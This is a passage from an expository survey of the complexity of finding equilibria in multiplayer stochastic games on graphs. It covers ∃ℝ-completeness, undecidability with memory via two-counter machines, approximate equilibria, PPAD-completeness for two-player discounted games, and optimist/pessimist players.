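At a terminal, the bound $r^i_v$ is at least player $i$'s reward. The strategies form an equilibrium from the initial vertex $v_0$ if these bounds can be chosen with $r^i_{v_0} \le z^i_{v_0}$ for every player. Payoff demands only add inequalities for $z^i_{v_0}$. As in the game with the coin, the equations for expected payoffs can have several solutions, so Ummels and Wojtczak first guess which edges have positive probability. This guess determines where the payoffs must be 0.

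### From payoff demands to bare existence

A game on a graph with cycles may have no stationary equilibrium. Deciding whether one exists is as hard as deciding whether there is one that meets given payoff demands, because a game can be built so that every stationary equilibrium meets those demands.

Hansen and Sølvsten let players 1, 2 and 3 each choose, in turn, whether to refuse to enter the equation game. If one of them refuses, a chance node leads with probability 1/2 to a terminal where all three receive twice their demands. Otherwise, players 4, 5 and 6 play the three-player cycle that has no stationary equilibrium, and players 1, 2 and 3 receive nothing. A refusal therefore gives players 1, 2 and 3 exactly their demands in expectation.

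If the equations have a solution, no player needs to refuse and the token never reaches the cycle. If they have none, at least one player's demand goes unmet in any stationary equilibrium of the equation game, and that player refuses. Players 4, 5 and 6 would then need a stationary equilibrium on the cycle, which is impossible. So the whole game has a stationary equilibrium exactly when the equations have a solution.

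The following table lists the main results for terminal rewards. It gives the numbers of players for which a proof is known, so some of the problems may be equally hard with fewer players.

| What the equilibrium must be like | Games | Players | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| positional, meets payoff demands | with chance nodes | 2 | NP-complete |
| stationary, meets payoff demands | no cycles | 7 | ∃ℝ-complete |
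| stationary, meets payoff demands | no cycles, no chance nodes | 13 | ∃ℝ-complete |
| stationary, one given player wins with probability 1 | no cycles, all rewards 0 or 1 | 8 | ∃ℝ-complete |
| stationary, any payoffs | with cycles | 7 | ∃ℝ-complete |
| stationary, any payoffs | with cycles, no chance nodes | 13 | ∃ℝ-complete |
| memory allowed, meets payoff demands | with cycles | 10, later 5 | undecidable |
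| memory allowed, meets payoff demands | with cycles, no chance nodes | 14 | undecidable |
| any finite memory, meets payoff demands | with cycles | 14 | undecidable |

The 13-player games use the construction in which three players replace a chance node. Hansen and Sølvsten credit the reduction from 10 players to 5 to Ankush Das and colleagues, who published it in a 2015 paper on equilibria without randomisation.

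Payoff demands make the problem NP-hard even with two players, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Michael Littman and colleagues proved this in 2006 for games on trees, and Hansen and Sølvsten give a version of the proof. In it, chance picks one of several items. Player 1 can give the item to player 2 or pass, and if player 1 passes, player 2 can give it to player 1 or throw it away. If the items are worth 3, 2 and 1 and are equally likely, each player can demand an average payoff of 1. To meet both demands, the players must divide the items into two groups of equal value, 3 and 2 + 1, without throwing any away.

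The players can't share an item by randomising. If player 2 gives the item away with any positive probability, player 1 always passes, so player 2 must give it away every time to avoid waste. Deciding whether a long list of items can be divided equally is a well-known NP-complete problem. Memory makes no difference here because the graph is a tree.

### Why memory makes the question undecidable

Ummels and Wojtczak prove undecidability by turning computer programs into games. The programs run on a machine with two counters, each holding a whole number. The machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or check whether a counter is at 0. These operations are enough to carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

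The game has ten players. Player 1 keeps the counters, and player 2 chooses the program's next step when that step depends on whether a counter is 0. The other eight players, four for each counter, make sure player 1 updates the counters correctly. Player 1 has to win with probability 1.

When chance selects a counter holding the number $k$ for inspection, player 1 should let the token reach a certain vertex with probability $c = 1/2^k$. At each step of the program, chance selects each counter with probability 1/4, and the inspection ends the game. With probability 1/2, chance selects neither counter and the program continues.

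Suppose that the program adds 1 to a counter, and let $c'$ be the probability that player 1 uses at the next step. It should be half of $c$. One of the watchers wins during this step or the next with probability

$$\tfrac14\left(1 - \tfrac{c}{4}\right) + \tfrac18\,c' \;=\; \tfrac14 - \tfrac{c}{16} + \tfrac{c'}{8},$$

which equals 1/4 exactly when $c' = c/2$. The program survives two steps with probability 1/4, so if every update is correct, this watcher's overall chance of winning is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots = \tfrac13$. Another watcher wins every inspection of this counter that the first one loses, and so wins with probability $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$.

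The first watcher can leave for a sure payoff of 1/3, and the second for 1/6. If player 1's errors lower either watcher's chance of winning, that watcher leaves and player 1 loses. Other watchers do the same at alternate steps, and subtraction and checks for 0 work similarly. So an equilibrium in which player 1 wins with probability 1 exists if and only if the program runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether such an equilibrium exists could also decide whether any given program halts.

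Player 1 needs memory because the token returns to the same vertices with different numbers in the counters, and these may require arbitrarily small probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). Player 1 doesn't need to randomise. When chance selects a counter for inspection, the token enters a loop that continues with probability 1/2 each time, and Player 1 can count the rounds and choose the special vertex after the $k$-th round.

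Three restrictions make the question decidable again:

- If the players have a fixed number of memory states, one can build that memory into the graph and look for a stationary equilibrium, which is possible in polynomial space. It doesn't help to require only that the memory be finite, because there is then no limit on how much to try.
- If the graph has no cycles, there are only finitely many histories. Hansen and Sølvsten leave the exact complexity of this case open.
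- If the demands say for every player that they must win with probability 1 or lose with probability 1, Ummels and Wojtczak give a polynomial-time algorithm for terminal rewards. No watcher can then have an expected payoff of 1/3.

### Accepting a small error

The undecidability proof depends on exact numbers. After 100 steps, the program is still running with probability $1/2^{100}$, so a mistake at that point hardly affects anyone's expected payoff. Approximate equilibria allow such small mistakes.

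In the approximate version of the problem, the algorithm must answer "yes" if an exact equilibrium meets the demands, and "no" if no epsilon-equilibrium meets them to within epsilon. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

Asadi and colleagues solve this version for stationary strategies. They prove that if an equilibrium meets the demands, so does one whose positive probabilities are all at least the inverse of a doubly exponential number, such as $2^{-2^n}$. Equations can force numbers this small. If $x_1 = 1/2$ and each later unknown is the square of the one before it, then $x_{11}$ is $1/2^{1024}$, and each further unknown doubles the exponent. Asadi and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium may need probabilities this small even with five players.

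A number as small as $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ takes a million places to write out in binary. The algorithm therefore guesses strategies in floating-point notation, which stores a few leading digits and an exponent, and the exponent for this number takes only 20 bits. Rounding changes the payoffs only slightly, so the result is still an approximate equilibrium. To check a guess, the algorithm determines how much each player could gain by changing strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. This takes one call per player to a subroutine that solves NP problems.

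The complexity class FNP with an NP oracle contains the search problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a subroutine that solves NP problems. Even the approximate problem is NP-hard.

*Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* gives the first approximate algorithm that allows the players any amount of memory. It covers stopping games, which end with probability 1 whatever the players do. The game with two counters is one of them. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* proceeds in three steps:

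1. In a game with $N$ non-terminal vertices whose smallest positive transition probability is $p$, there is at least a $p^N$ chance of stopping within every $N$ moves. After sufficiently many moves, play is therefore so unlikely to continue that all players can switch to stationary strategies without changing anyone's payoff by much.
2. For each player, the algorithm needs only two numbers: their expected payoff and the most they could get by changing strategy. The difference between them shows whether the strategies are an epsilon-equilibrium.
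3. The algorithm divides the space of these numbers into small cubes and works out which cubes the players can reach with one move of memory, with two, and so on.

The whole calculation takes exponential time, so allowing a small tolerance makes an undecidable problem decidable. The same paper proves that the problem with this tolerance is PSPACE-hard, even when the players take turns and cannot randomise.

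### Discounted games

Since a discounted game always has a stationary equilibrium, the question is how hard it is to compute one.

For two players, Hansen and Nie prove that this problem is in PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path followed from one end must eventually reach another end. The path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the whole class. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang had already proved that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. Computing an equilibrium of an ordinary two-player table game is also PPAD-complete.

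Hansen and Nie's proof separates finding values from finding strategies. Given each vertex's value to each player in some equilibrium, linear programming finds strategies that produce these values. Finding the values would normally require multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown values, which the standard tools for PPAD do not allow. This is unnecessary with two players, because when player 1 mixes equally good actions, the mixture affects only player 2's value, which can be anything between the lowest and highest values those actions give player 2. With three players, one mixture would have to give both other players the right values at once.

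If all the numbers in a two-player game are rational, the proof also shows that some stationary equilibrium is rational.

Finding an approximate equilibrium can be just as hard. Hansen and Nie show this for a discount factor of 1/2, rewards between 0 and 1 and any error below about 0.0006. Their proof builds logic gates out of vertices. In a "not" gate, player 1 can take a fixed reward or move to a vertex where player 2 chooses 0 or 1, and is rewarded there only if player 2 chooses 1. If player 2 is likely to choose 1, player 1 moves there, which counts as choosing 0. If player 2 is likely to choose 0, player 1 takes the fixed reward, which counts as choosing 1.

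Three players can force irrational probabilities. Hansen and Nie use a cycle much like the one without a stationary equilibrium, but with a discount factor of 1/2. Each player can pass or leave. One version has these rewards:

| Who | Reward when a player leaves |
|---|---|
| the player who leaves | 1 |
| the previous player on the cycle | 466/7, about 66.6 |
| the next player on the cycle | −680/7, about −97.1 |

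In the only stationary equilibrium, all three pass with the same probability $x$. A player who passes gets the high reward after one more move if the next player leaves, and the low reward after two more moves if the player after that leaves. With discounting, leaving and passing are equally good when

$$1 \;=\; (1-x)\cdot\tfrac{233}{7} \;-\; x(1-x)\cdot\tfrac{170}{7} \;+\; \tfrac18x^2.$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is $x = (1612 - 252\sqrt2)/1367$, which is about 0.919. By choosing other rewards, one can replace $\sqrt2$ with the square root of any positive whole number.

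A fourth player can then compare $\sqrt{a_1} + \dots + \sqrt{a_n}$ with a given number $t$ by choosing between a fixed reward and entering one of several such cycles at random. The average value of the cycles depends on the sum, and with suitable rewards they are the better choice exactly when the sum is greater than $t$. An algorithm that finds the equilibrium would therefore also solve the square-root sum problem, which asks whether this sum is at most $t$.

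The two sides of this comparison can be extremely close. For example, $\sqrt{999{,}999} + \sqrt{1{,}000{,}001}$ is less than 2,000 by only about 0.00000000025. With more square roots the difference can be much smaller, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell which side is larger, although exact equality is easy to check. Elder (2026), in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, describes finding a polynomial-time solution as a longstanding open problem. Elder also explains that OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming, from the same month, does not settle it, because writing the problem as a linear program would require putting the square roots into the input. Meiburg improves the upper bound by showing that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm could solve the problem with a subroutine for the first level of the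 counting hierarchy.

Ummels and Wojtczak had found the same obstacle in games without discounting. In one of their games, $\sqrt p$ is the highest payoff a player can get in a stationary equilibrium where another player wins with probability 1. They also need four players to compare sums.

The exact complexity of finding an equilibrium in discounted games with three or more players is open. The problem is in FIXP, the class of problems that can be expressed as finding fixed points of functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Hansen and Nie ask whether it is also as hard as every problem in that class.

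Payoff demands make discounted games harder in a different way. When players may use memory, Brice shows that an algorithm can eventually confirm that no equilibrium meets the demands whenever that is the case, but it is unknown whether an algorithm can always confirm that one does. Any algorithm that decides between the two cases would also solve the target discounted-sum problem, which is to determine whether some endless sequence of two given rewards has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given number. Nobody knows whether that problem is decidable.

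### Players who look only at the best or the worst case

Changing what the players want is another way to make payoff demands decidable. Brice studies players with extreme attitudes to risk. An optimist judges strategies by the highest payoff that has positive probability, and a pessimist by the lowest. In Brice's example of a lottery that either wins €10,000 or loses €100, an optimist values the lottery at €10,000 and a pessimist at −€100. In an extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium, no optimist can improve their best case, and no pessimist their worst case, by changing strategy alone.

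Such players care only about which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. Player 7 in the equation game would no longer distinguish $x_2 = 0.5$ from $x_2 = 0.4$, and the players who watch the counters would not distinguish 1/4 from 1/8. The constructions that encode numbers as probabilities therefore stop working.

Brice proves that deciding whether some equilibrium meets given payoff demands is NP-complete when every player is an optimist or a pessimist, even though players may use memory. If all players are optimists, the problem is P-complete, meaning it is solvable in polynomial time and as hard as any problem that is. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* extends the NP-completeness result to stopping games with simultaneous moves, where equilibria that need only polynomial memory still suffice.
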